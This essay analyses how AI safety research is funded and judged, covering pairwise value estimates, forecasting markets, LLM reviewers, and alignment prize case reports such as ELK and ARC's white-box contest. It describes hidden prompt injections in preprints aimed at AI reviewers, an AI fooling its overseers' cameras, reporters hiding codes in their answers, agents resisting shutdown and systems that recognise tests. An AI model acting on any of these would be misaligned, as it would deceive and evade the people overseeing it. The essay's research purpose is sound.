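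Even a slight ability to judge proposals may still be worth using. Suppose 40 proposals pass the first check and there is money for ten. Thirty-nine are worth $100,000 each, and one is worth $10 million. A lottery gives the best proposal a 25% chance. A panel whose scores are only as accurate as the NIH's were in that middle range would give it roughly a 30% chance, which adds about $470,000 to the expected value of the grants. If three reviewers spend five hours on each proposal at $150 an hour, the ranking costs $90,000, so it is well worth doing. If the best proposal is worth only $1 million, the ranking adds about $42,000, which is less than it costs, so a lottery is better.

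The choice between ranking and a lottery therefore depends on how unequal the proposals are. Many AI safety funders think a few projects produce most of the value, which favours ranking. But the calculation assumes the panel has no bias against unusual ideas. If the best proposal is also the strangest, the panel may give it less than a 25% chance. Lotteries encourage people to submit several adequate proposals instead of one good one, unless the funder limits entries.

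### Putting numbers on finished research

A prize jury only has to rank entries, but a retroactive fund that pays according to value also has to estimate how much better one result is than another. *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Nuño Sempere, 2022) tested whether people can make such estimates. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and has funded much AI safety work.

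Six researchers each spent an hour or two comparing 15 works, from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's 1948 paper that founded information theory. They used an app to view two works at a time and estimate how many times as valuable one was as the other. Sempere gave one work a value of 1 and measured the rest against it.

In Sempere's example, a researcher compares work B with the unit, A, by three routes.

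- Through works X and Y: B is worth three of X, each X is worth two of Y, and each Y is worth ten of A. This puts B at 3 × 2 × 10 = 60.
- Through work N: B is worth five of N, and each N is worth four of A. This puts B at 20.
- Directly: the researcher puts B at 25.

Sempere took the geometric mean, the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, which puts B at about 31. In a geometric mean, an answer ten times too high cancels out one ten times too low.

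The routes often disagreed by much more than this. One participant's chain of comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another (2 × 100 × 2), but he put the ratio at 33 when he compared them directly. The geometric mean of the two answers is 115. A commenter, Ryan Carey, suggested placing all the works on a logarithmic scale and finding the positions that best fit all the comparisons. For these four comparisons his method gives about 62, because it gives less weight to a chain of three guesses than to one direct answer. The choice of averaging method therefore changes the payment by a factor of nearly two. Jonas Moss examined the statistics further in *estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, a post about Sempere's method.

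The researchers mostly agreed on the order of the works, but not on how much more valuable one was than another. One thought the best work was about 126,000 times as valuable as the worst, and another thought about 4 trillion times. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 40 million. Linch Zhang, one of the participants, commented that he had very little intuition for the effect of a piece of research unless he had thought about it deeply, because most of the effect depends on whether a few specific things happen, such as a funder changing a decision.

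This favours prizes with fixed sums for first, second and third place over payments proportional to value. A committee could probably agree on which of two papers deserved more money, but would struggle to agree on whether the winner should get ten times as much or a thousand times as much.

### Whether discussion helps

Later that year, Sempere's *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* tried the method on nine real grants, four years after Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had made them. It again used six researchers, four of them from the first exercise. They estimated each grant's counterfactual value both with the pairwise app and with a tree in which they compared similar grants with each other before comparing the groups. They gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer.

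Many of the ranges didn't overlap, even when the same person had used both methods on the same grant. The participants then saw their two sets of answers, gave a best guess, talked for an hour and estimated again. One participant assigned 71% of the nine grants' total value to a single $429,770 grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI. Most of the group thought several other grants were nearly worthless, and people disagreed about how much harm a grant could do.

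After the discussion the ranges mostly overlapped, but this is only limited evidence of agreement. For one grant the final ranges included 48 to 90, −16 to 54 and 0.1 to 1,000, and the last is wide enough to overlap with almost any other range. Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy and says social pressure could also explain it. He suggests checking the result against a separate group that hadn't heard the discussion.

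The exercise took only about three to five hours of work per grant, including the organiser's time. Sempere estimated that evaluating every grant in effective altruism each year would take the equivalent of half to two full-time jobs. For important decisions, though, he recommends writing out the steps by which a project is supposed to help.

He gave the Oxford group as an example. He guessed a 12% chance that someone builds human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain if so, and a 90% chance that DeepMind is then the builder. He guessed that the group's work raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Multiplying these gives

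0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16%,

the amount by which the group reduces the risk of catastrophe. Sempere's own answer was 0.081%, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. When he replaced the single guesses with ranges, and changed his mind about one of them, he got 0.52%. The method is therefore no more precise than the comparisons, but a reader can find the mistake and argue about each number separately. Nobody can do that with a statement that one grant is 3.3 times as valuable as another.

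### Forecasting what the judges will decide

Careful evaluation takes time that funders often lack, so some have asked forecasters to predict its result. In 2022 Clearer Thinking, which makes online tools for better decisions, received more than 630 applications for grants funded by the FTX Future Fund. Two reviewers scored each application on the project's value if it succeeded, the quality of the plan, the team's ability and the project's relevance to the funder. The organisers adjusted the scores for each reviewer's harshness, kept the top 58 applications and narrowed them to 37 finalists by voting.

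Twenty-eight finalists for funding from Clearer Thinking agreed to let anyone bet on whether their projects would be funded, using the prediction market site Manifold. The 20 most profitable traders shared $10,000, and a further $250 went to each of the 12 arguments that most changed the organisers' minds.

Both payments reward people for agreeing with the judges or influencing them. A trader who knew that a project was excellent but that the organisers disliked its topic would make money by betting against it. Because the organisers could read the market before deciding, a rise in a project's price might have helped get it funded. Clearer Thinking's payment for arguments seems more useful for choosing projects, because a good argument can keep the judges from making a mistake.

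Manifold ran similar markets on Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prizes, a contest for essays about new areas to fund. The favourite won first place, and another winner ranked fourth in the markets, but no forecaster had bet in favour of the other two winners. With only four winners this is weak evidence, though it fits the NeurIPS finding that judges' top choices are hard to predict.

Forecasts would be more useful if they let a fund evaluate fewer projects. Suppose a retroactive fund wants to rate 100 finished projects, and a careful evaluation costs $5,000. Evaluating them all would cost $500,000. The fund could instead have forecasters predict every rating, then spend $50,000 evaluating ten projects chosen at random, and pay the forecasters according to their accuracy on those ten. Because each project would have only a one-in-ten chance of being evaluated, the fund would have to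 offer about ten times as much per correct forecast to get the same effort.

Forecasting can also let a fund pay researchers sooner, based on what traders expect a panel to decide in three years, when more evidence is available. But traders can't remove the randomness in the panel's verdict. If half of all possible panels would approve a project, the best forecast is 50%, and better information about the project won't improve it. The fund would gain more by having traders predict the average verdict of several panels, or something the panel can't influence, such as how many AI companies use the researcher's method.

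The rules settled each Clearer Thinking market on the organisers' decision, whether or not the project was ever paid. Even a perfect forecast of that decision couldn't have shown applicants whether they would get the money, and the FTX Future Fund collapsed that autumn.

### Language models as reviewers

An AI model can read a proposal in minutes, so funders would save a great deal if its judgement were good. The largest trial of 2025, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), tested an AI system that comments on reviews rather than papers. The system pointed out vague criticisms, misunderstandings and rude remarks in more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews, and researchers who compared the reviews without knowing their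 origin found the revised ones more informative. People still made the decisions, so the trial doesn't show whether a model can pick the better paper.

An AI reviewer may be easy to manipulate. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* reported finding 17 preprints with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as white text on a white background telling them to give only positive reviews. A funder can remove hidden text by converting each document to a plain format.

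It's harder to stop applicants from testing their proposals on the model that will judge them. Suppose a model's score is the sum of a proposal's real quality and an equally variable response to its wording. An applicant with an average idea asks the model to score 20 rewordings and submits the best one. Nearly four times out of five, that version will beat an unpolished proposal whose real quality is one standard deviation higher. Good wording also sways human panels, but applicants can't consult them 20 times before the deadline. A funder could keep its model and instructions secret, although applicants might get similar results from any popular model.

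Models can also agree with each other for bad reasons. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that judged a paper only by counting its references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Ten copies of the same model are likely to make most of the same mistakes, so averaging their scores removes much less error than averaging ten people's would. A funder can compare a model's ratings with a person's, as one fund manager has done with Claude, but a close match may only mean that both make the same mistakes. To detect shared mistakes, the funder needs cases where the answer is known, such as old projects whose results appeared after the model's training ended.

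### Paying people to check AI-produced mathematics

Mathematics should be the easiest field for checking AI-produced research, because a proof is either valid or not. In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model. Some of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nine days later the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science, announced a joint $15 million commitment with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with such results.

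NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are each contributing $5 million, and that Anthropic's share includes computing and access to Claude. The foundation will award the money, partly through an open call for proposals. The money will fund workshops and other projects in which mathematicians evaluate recent AI-assisted results, learn to use the tools and agree on standards. The companies will therefore pay for much of the evaluation of their work without choosing who does it.

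Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026) explains why mathematicians are still needed when a computer can check the proof. The proof checker Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. People still have to understand how the proof works and judge whether the result matters and what else it could be used for.

The fund is a sign that expert attention is becoming scarcer than results, at least in mathematics. The same may soon be true of some safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's AI agents had cost $128 by the time they overtook the best human proposal. That would pay for about 51 minutes of expert checking at the rate the human researchers earned.

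Safety funders will also get less help from proof checkers. A computer could confirm the off-switch theorem, but not whether the people who will oversee advanced AI systems are as rational as the theorem assumes.

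## Case reports: alignment prizes decided by judges

The organisers of one early alignment prize came to think that the time it took was a bigger burden than the money. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev announced the AI Alignment Prize on the forum LessWrong in November 2017. Paul Christiano, one of the two researchers behind the idea of impact certificates, provided the $5,000 in prize money. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) allowed technical, philosophical or strategic entries of any length, as long as they concerned AI smarter than people and first appeared online within the next two months. The judging would be subjective, and Christiano had the final say.

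### Four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize

One of the organisers, cousin_it (2018), reported in the forum post *Announcement* that they had received more than 40 entries, many more than they had hoped for. The organisers tripled the prize money to $15,000 and split it among six people. The first prize of $5,000 went to Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for a post that sorts the Goodhart effect into distinct kinds of failure. Three more rounds followed in 2018.

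| Round | Open for | Entries | Winners | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | about 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | 2½ months | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 2½ months | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 5½ months | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

Part of the fall may be due to a change in counting, because the organisers counted entries in the first two rounds and participants in the third. But Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) were worried enough to make the fourth round more than twice as long, and it still drew only ten entries. They then closed the contest. LessWrong's summary page, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, gives the total paid as $50,000, although the rounds it lists add up to $60,000.

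Entries fell while the average payment per entry rose fivefold, which is odd if people were entering for the money. A reader made this point in a comment below the final announcement (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, *Announcement*), arguing that fewer rivals mean better odds, so the number of entries should settle somewhere above zero. One of the organisers replied that nobody does good safety work for a chance at $5,000. He said entrants cared more about prestige, and a contest with fewer entrants has less prestige, so each small round makes the next one smaller. He thought ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. He also admitted that he didn't enjoy working on a project that wasn't growing.

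The organiser was probably right about the money. At $150 an hour, the rate that Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid safety researchers in 2026, $375 covers two and a half hours of work. One entrant explained the decline differently, saying that about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research entered early on, saw how polished the winning entries were, and gave up.

### Work that would have happened anyway

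The second round's first prize went to a 67-page paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement of the winners objected that the paper had been in the works before the contest, so a prize meant to stimulate new research had not produced any.

The reply, apparently from Christiano, made two points. First, he wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money, and refusing to pay for work already under way would "save" money only in the sense that he would have it instead of a researcher. Second, if the judges rewarded only work that the prize had caused, every winner would have to make their work look as if the prize had caused it. The second point is stronger, because the first is a reason to support good researchers, which a grant would do as well.

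Readers resumed the dispute when the contest closed. One had stopped thinking about the prize because the winners seemed to be mostly established people who would have done the work anyway. Another agreed that paying such people for the first few months wastes money, but argued that a prize is meant to change what researchers expect over several years. Someone whose idea needs six months of thought will start only if they are confident that the prize will still exist by then. If few people are capable of good alignment research, a year may be too short for newcomers to learn the field and win. This reader wanted organisers to commit to running a prize for a long time. Someone replied that such a commitment would take a lot of both money and trust.

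A one-year contest can't show what a five-year contest would have done. But several participants described how the prize had affected them:

- Garrabrant's winning post had sat in his drafts folder for months, about 20% written. He said that he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize, and that finishing it started him writing in public.
- Vanessa Kosoy, who won $7,500 in the third round for an essay setting out her mathematical research agenda, would probably not have written it then. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem.
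- Alexander Turner, then a student, won $2,500 in the same round for work on stopping AI systems from causing side effects. He had spent five to ten hours a week on it, but he had developed it for a job application and a statistics course.
- A forum member made a serious attempt at alignment research for the first time. He was sure that the money wasn't the reason, and guessed that the prize had told him researchers wanted to hear from amateurs.
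- Another reader thought about writing more for the prize and never did.

Prizewinners have some reason to be generous to the people who paid them, but Garrabrant and Kosoy give specific accounts, and both say the prize persuaded them to finish and publish ideas they already had. That could be good value for a few thousand dollars, but getting existing ideas published achieves much less than funding the research itself.

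Some of the winning work was developed further or attracted later funding. Garrabrant and David Manheim turned the post on the Goodhart effect into a paper. In 2023 ALTER, a research organisation, offered $50,000 for the best contribution to Kosoy's agenda, with the chance of a research job. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects, gave Turner $91,500 between 2020 and 2022 and approved another $220,000 in 2023, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues' *April 2023* (2023), the fund's grant report. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the grants, disagreed with much of Turner's research direction but thought the grants were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years.

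Habryka, a specialist funder, also recommended $100,000 for Kosoy five years after her agenda won the prize. He couldn't judge the agenda directly, so he relied mainly on references. Her work is technically dense, and he had found nobody who could explain it to him fairly simply.

Kosoy already worked with MIRI and Turner was already applying for alignment jobs, so they might have had the same careers without the contest.

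One reader proposed splitting the prize in two. A conventional award would add to the field's prestige. A second prize would pay out whenever a good enough entry arrived, minus any salary or grants the author had already received for the work, so a salaried researcher would usually get nothing and a student working in the evenings would get the full sum. The organiser wrote instead that beginners need small, steady rewards, so a flat subsidy for study and mentoring might work better than a competition. Mowshowitz promised that within a month he would write up what he had learned. Readers kept reminding him, and one who looked for the write-up later couldn't find it.

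### Judging by counterexample

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, which ran a contest in early 2022 on the much narrower question of how to get an AI system to tell people what it knows (eliciting latent knowledge). Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explains the problem with the example of an AI that operates the defences of a vault holding a diamond, which people check on through cameras. A robber, or the AI itself, might tamper with the cameras so that the diamond appears safe after it has gone.

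Suppose the AI's internal state contains the fact that the picture is fake. Researchers could train a second program, called a reporter, to read that state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", rewarding it for answers they can confirm. But two very different reporters would earn the full reward: a direct translator, which reports what that state contains, and a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, and people can't check the answers in those cases. A lie detector like Lena's would have the same weakness if she trained it only on lies that people had caught.

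The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked for training methods that would produce the direct translator. The judges answered each proposal with a counterexample, a possible scenario for the AI and the world in which the method would still produce the human simulator. A proposal that survived every counterexample published in advance earned at least $5,000, even if the judges then found a new one that defeated it, and the best ideas could earn up to $50,000. Later entries also had to survive any new counterexamples the judges posted. Entrants could submit a rough outline for early feedback. The Center also paid $11,000 in recognition prizes to four people who had made proposals before the contest began.

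One winning proposal, by Sam Marks, starts with a robber who blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and less time on each later attempt. By the tenth, it goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody watching can notice. What happens in the vault is almost the same on the ninth and tenth attempts, so an honest reporter's answer hardly changes. A human simulator says the diamond is gone on the first nine attempts, then says it is safe on the tenth. Marks therefore proposed penalising reporters whose answers jump when the AI's internal state has barely changed.

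The judges replied that an AI might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. With an AI like that, the honest reporter's answers would change abruptly, and the penalty could favour the dishonest reporter.

The most popular proposal was to reward the reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as predicting the first AI's internal state. The judges' first objection was that a reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Some entrants had prevented this by stripping out the wording or by asking only questions with a few possible answers. The judges' second objection was that a reporter could still hide a code in answers nobody can check, such as those about events on the dark side of the moon. The judges gave an honourable mention and $1,000 to proposals defeated by the first objection, and a prize to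 those defeated only by the second.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. No proposal earned the full $50,000.

This way of judging has an advantage over the scoring panels at NeurIPS, because a losing entrant gets an argument that anyone can examine. The judging still relied a good deal on opinion. The Alignment Research Center admitted to many fuzzy decisions, slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and mistakes that it didn't have time to correct. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the 30 proposals submitted before 14 January earned $70,000, or about $2,300 each. If the final total includes that money, the other 167 earned about $1,200 each. Later entries may have been weaker, or the growing list of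 counterexamples may have made prizes harder to win.

The prize money bought modest research results. The judges learned some new tricks and counterexamples, but most entries explored approaches that the Alignment Research Center had already considered. The Center later described a different problem as central to its approach, namely how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent. None of the prizewinning families of proposals addressed that problem.

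The contest did better at another of its main purposes, helping people understand the problem well enough to contribute. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, would have won $15,000 if he hadn't sat on the Alignment Research Center's board. He was already connected to the field, but as a grantmaker rather than an alignment theorist. The Long-Term Future Fund then paid for a retreat where winners could meet professional researchers. The fund put the cost at $54,543 in its write-up.

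### The AI Alignment Awards and their panel

The AI Alignment Awards, announced in November 2022 and funded by Open Philanthropy, were meant mainly for people who had never done alignment research. One contest was on preventing or detecting goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was on ensuring that powerful AI systems let people switch them off. This is part of what researchers call corrigibility, and it became the subject of further prizes in 2026.

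Entrants wrote up to 500 words and could attach longer material. The organisers offered up to $100,000 but warned that most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000. An early version of the rules gave half the marks for explaining how the proposal would help, a quarter for understanding the problem and a quarter for admitting the proposal's limits. Its entry length, deadline and limit on the number of entries differed from those on the contest's website until a reader pointed this out.

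In 2023 the AI Alignment Awards announced the winners of seven main prizes, chosen from 118 entries. The prizes ranged from $5,000 to $16,000 and totalled $61,000, and honourable mentions got $1,000 each. The largest prize was about a sixth of the $100,000 ceiling. That is consistent with the organisers' warning, but entrants had to trust that a panel free to pay less would recognise an idea worth the full amount. The early rules did guarantee at least three final prizes of $5,000 or more for each question. This is a weak form of the remedy in Maurer and Scotchmer's model, under which the funder can't save money by understating the quality of the entries.

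The top prize went to Elliott Thornley, who proved that, under certain conditions, more useful agents will try to prevent or cause their own shutdown in more situations. He suggested training agents to have no preference about when shutdown happens. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for an impossibility result about two rules that seem reasonable for an agent that should be indifferent to shutdown:

1. If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, prefer the one with the higher average score.
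2. If one action scores higher than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, prefer that action.

The following four actions, made up for illustration, show the conflict.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first rule makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D. The second makes it prefer B to C (1 beats 0, and 11 beats 10) and D to A. These preferences are circular, so any solution to the shutdown problem has to break one of the rules. Any competent reader can check this proof, but readers may disagree about whether it brings a solution closer. Nate Soares, one of the judges, expected it to be a useful tool for analysing proposals.

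John Wentworth, another judge, wrote that Thane Ruthenis's proposal wasn't particularly promising, as Ruthenis himself recognised, but showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. It won $11,000. Rewarding that grasp makes sense in a contest designed to find talented people, although Ruthenis had already won a prize in the contest on latent knowledge. Another $6,000 went to a project by Ethan Perez and three colleagues that used language models to generate 154 sets of test questions for other models. A project that large can hardly have depended on the prize. Perez had advised the contest, so the other three shared the money.

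The sharpest criticism concerned the judges. When the contest opened, a commenter whom the organisers called Jan skimmed the publication records of the four researchers on the panel and found a total of one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference. He thought the four could judge the entries well, but he worried that outsiders would see a movement that had hundreds of thousands of dollars and couldn't find one senior researcher to take it seriously.

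Sam Bowman, a machine learning researcher, agreed. He wrote that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small, insular community would look suspicious to established researchers, and that the damage could cancel out much of the benefit even if the contest was fair and had good results. Bowman was helping with a prize for measured results. He said it had some of the same problems but reduced them with more precise criteria and a larger, more varied panel.

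The organisers answered that they had picked judges who understood the two problems, which few people had studied in any depth. Lauro Langosco was first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, and Soares was first author of a foundational paper on corrigibility. The organisers agreed that precise criteria and a diverse panel are better, other things being equal, but said that nobody had yet defined these problems well enough for precise criteria. They also weren't trying to attract established researchers. Jan was unconvinced. He guessed that more than 60% of the people in his laboratory would react as he and Bowman had described, and thought this was easy to fix.

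Both sides had a point, since a panel can be competent without outsiders believing it is. The organisers could have kept their specialists and added one or two well-known professors, and they did ask for names. In the end, Soares, Wentworth and Richard Ngo judged the final round, and Langosco helped with the first.

A third critic, who had written several papers on corrigibility and was one of the few specialists in it, raised a problem that more famous judges would not solve. He associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment needs a complete scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat more modest proposals. The contest offered money for progress on corrigibility, but he thought other people had already solved most of the technical side, and he listed papers with mathematical proofs. He believed the remaining task was to make companies use the methods.

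### The Future Fund's promise

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced its Worldview Prize. The fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its published estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. Entries were due in December, but in November FTX went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned, and the contest ended. No prizes were paid.

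The promise covered about three months and failed within two, because all the money depended on one company. Entrants could lose by trusting the staff even if the staff were honest. Investors in a certificate would have to rely on a similar promise for several years. Holding the prize money in a trust would have protected entrants better, although the bankruptcy court might still have claimed it. The AI Alignment Awards opened in the same month as the collapse and paid in full, because their money came from Open Philanthropy.

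The damage spread to researchers who had never dealt with the Future Fund. At the end of 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants because less money was available for work on the long-term future. It calculated that 28% of its grants from earlier that year would have failed the new standard. A researcher who had planned a project expecting good work to find a buyer would have faced much the same problem.

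Essays written for the Worldview Prize still had another possible outlet, because by 23 November Open Philanthropy had announced its own contest on AI worldviews. Entries had to address the probability that human-level AI would arrive by 2043, or the probability of catastrophe from losing control of it. In 2023 Open Philanthropy chose its winners from 135 submissions. First prizes were $50,000 and second prizes $37,500, far more than the AI Alignment Awards paid.

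Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one first prize for arguing that interest rates would be much higher if financial markets expected transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing that human evolution gives no evidence that AI systems' abilities will suddenly outrun their training in safe behaviour. A second-prize essay estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems will by default pretend to share their trainers' goals.

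A contest like this avoids part of the verification problem, because the funder knows whether an essay persuaded it, but a persuasive essay can still be wrong. The winning arguments also don't seem to have changed the funder's views much in the long run. Three years later the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, said that transformative AI may arrive within a few years.

Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which forecasters and experts debated risks to humanity's survival. Open Philanthropy called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute in December 2022, so the $75,000 probably mattered more as recognition than as funding.

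### Prizes of $10 million and more

Before the collapse, funders had discussed much larger prizes. Rethink Priorities' quick 2022 study set its upper limit at $1 billion because Karnofsky had tentatively expressed interest in spending about that much. One target on the Future Fund's list of project ideas was to reverse-engineer every part of a neural network as large as GoogLeNet, an image-recognition system from 2014. Another was to make image recognition almost impossible to fool without lowering its average performance.

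The main argument for such prizes is that the field is small. The study estimated that people had spent 3.1 million hours on AI safety. Its middle guess was that a very large prize would add 175,000 hours, or about 5%, and some might come from brilliant mathematicians or computer scientists who would otherwise never have looked at the subject. According to the study, $100 million would probably attract nearly as many entries as $1 billion. One adviser preferred several contests of $10 million each, with separate questions for theorists, machine learning engineers, mathematicians and philosophers.

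A colleague of the study's author pointed out that established computer scientists already earn well and would give up a lot by dropping their current work, so the people most attracted by money may not be the best researchers. High salaries would at least pay for full-time work. If nobody wins a prize, the funder keeps its money, but a well-known contest that failed could make alignment research look vague or frivolous and discourage researchers from pursuing it.

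The biggest obstacle is the lack of a suitable question, one that matters for the hardest parts of alignment but that outsiders can work on without first adopting an unusual view of the world. The study cites an estimate that between zero and five people were comparing research agendas in the way needed to find such a question.

The smaller contests show how judging a $100 million prize could go wrong. In the contest on latent knowledge, a complete solution meant a method for which the judges couldn't think of a counterexample. That standard is good enough for a $20,000 prize. For a $100 million prize, the judges would have to decide how long to search, and someone might still find a counterexample soon after they paid. Solutions to the shutdown problem would be even harder to judge. Snyder's proof shows that every solution has to give up something desirable, so the judges would have to decide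 which sacrifices to accept. If a $100 million prize for corrigibility had existed in 2022, the critic who thought the technical problem was mostly solved could have immediately submitted his list of papers.

Engineering targets are easier to check, but meeting one may not achieve what the prize was meant to achieve. A complete account of a network from 2014 might do little to explain today's language models, and the judges would still have to agree on what "complete" means. The study recommends testing a question before offering a large prize for it. Nearly all alignment researchers should accept the question, the intended entrants should like it, and a strong sceptic should have tried to find fault with it. It isn't clear that nearly all alignment researchers would have accepted either question in the AI Alignment Awards.

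The study also reports that researchers are much more willing to enter a contest if its topic already belongs to mainstream research, a lesson from earlier safety contests run by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. This suggests waiting to offer a prize until a well-cited paper has defined the problem precisely. But by then many researchers will be working on the problem anyway, and the prize will again pay for work it did not cause.

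## Case reports: contests for evaluations and for results that can be scored

In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had judged entries to its 2022 contest by looking for counterexamples, opened a contest in which a computed score determines most of the prize money. AIcrowd, which hosts programming contests, runs it. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) explained that ARC could now express some of its core problems as numerical scores for other people to improve.

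### Estimating a network's average output

The contest uses simple, untrained neural networks. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. All the weights are random draws from a bell curve. An entrant's program receives the weights and has to estimate the average output of each neuron in the final layer when the network's inputs are also random draws from a bell curve. jamesrahenry, an entrant, describes this as guessing what the average would be over a billion runs.

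The obvious method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. For example, a single neuron with one input and a weight of 2 has a true average output of 2/√(2π), or about 0.798. An average over 10,000 runs typically misses this by about 0.012, and over a million runs by about 0.0012. A program that reads the weight can calculate the exact answer in one step. ARC calls methods that use the weights in this way white-box or mechanistic.

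The exact formula works only for the first layer. Inputs to later layers are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve, so a white-box program has to approximate, and its errors build up from layer to layer.

AIcrowd limits how much arithmetic a program may do. In both of the phases with prizes, the limit is equivalent to about 65,000 runs of the network. A program's score on each network is

mean squared error × max(0.1, computation used / computation allowed),

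and the lowest average score wins. If an entrant runs the network twice as often, the squared error halves but the second factor doubles, so the score stays the same. Extra sampling is therefore useless once a program uses more than a tenth of its allowance, and entrants have to find better methods.

ARC promised at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced another $50,000 for Phase 1. In Phase 2, the three best scores earn $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000, and ARC will award another $20,000 for the best algorithmic idea. The Phase 1 prizes are half as large.

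### Why ARC cares about random networks

Hilton and colleagues want to find out whether a highly capable AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on many test cases may not answer this, because it may recognise the tests, so they would rather work out its behaviour from its weights. That is difficult even for tiny trained networks, so ARC is starting with networks that have random weights. It hopes to adapt the methods to trained networks later by following how each training step changes the weights.

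The contest tests only the start of this plan. If nobody can adapt the methods to trained networks, even a perfect entry will do little for safety. ARC thought a contest on trained networks would be harder to design, because entrants could use a lot of computing power beforehand to fit a predictor without understanding how the networks work.

A high score also wouldn't settle the question about human control, because a program could estimate a network's average output almost perfectly and still miss something the network does once in a billion runs. Sampling is fairly good at estimating averages but bad at finding rare events. ARC is betting that the mathematics needed to estimate averages better will also help with rare events, which is plausible but untested.

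### The methods that did well in Phase 1

Hilton and colleagues strongly expected the best programs to avoid sampling entirely. In Phase 1, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, the leading methods were mostly variations on sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the organisers then made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep so that ARC's preferred kind of method could compete.

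A network's shape strongly affects how white-box methods compare with sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's AI-assisted survey of the published entries, describes an entrant's comparison of a basic white-box method with plain sampling, with equal compute for each. The two were about equally accurate on networks of the Phase 1 size. The white-box method did better as networks got wider and worse as they got deeper, but on networks 1,024 neurons wide it stayed ahead to a depth of at least 48 layers. The new shape should therefore suit it, although the best entrants use much more sophisticated sampling than the plain version tested.

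Team Puffi entered programs of both kinds, and its results show how far the score can depart from what ARC wants. These are public Phase 1 scores, in billionths.

| Entry | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Team Puffi's white-box program | 1,653 |
| Plain sampling with the full allowance | about 650 |
| Team Puffi's program that runs the network on 66,048 chosen inputs | 91 |
| Leading program after a final rescore | 18 |
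| Two programs that disappeared in the rescore | 1.5 and 0.1 |

On the final layer of the Phase 1 networks, the white-box program had 77% less error than an earlier ARC method. ARC hopes for this sort of progress, but the program scored 18 times worse than the team's other entry and couldn't have won a score prize.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set up the judged prize to reward this sort of work. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC will award the prize, at its discretion, to the method that most improves ARC's understanding. ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and AI-written code that nobody can decipher. Combining the judged prize with the main prizes seems sensible, but the judged prize is only a fifth of the main prize money in each phase. A team that can either refine a sampler or develop a new idea still has more to gain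 from refining the sampler.

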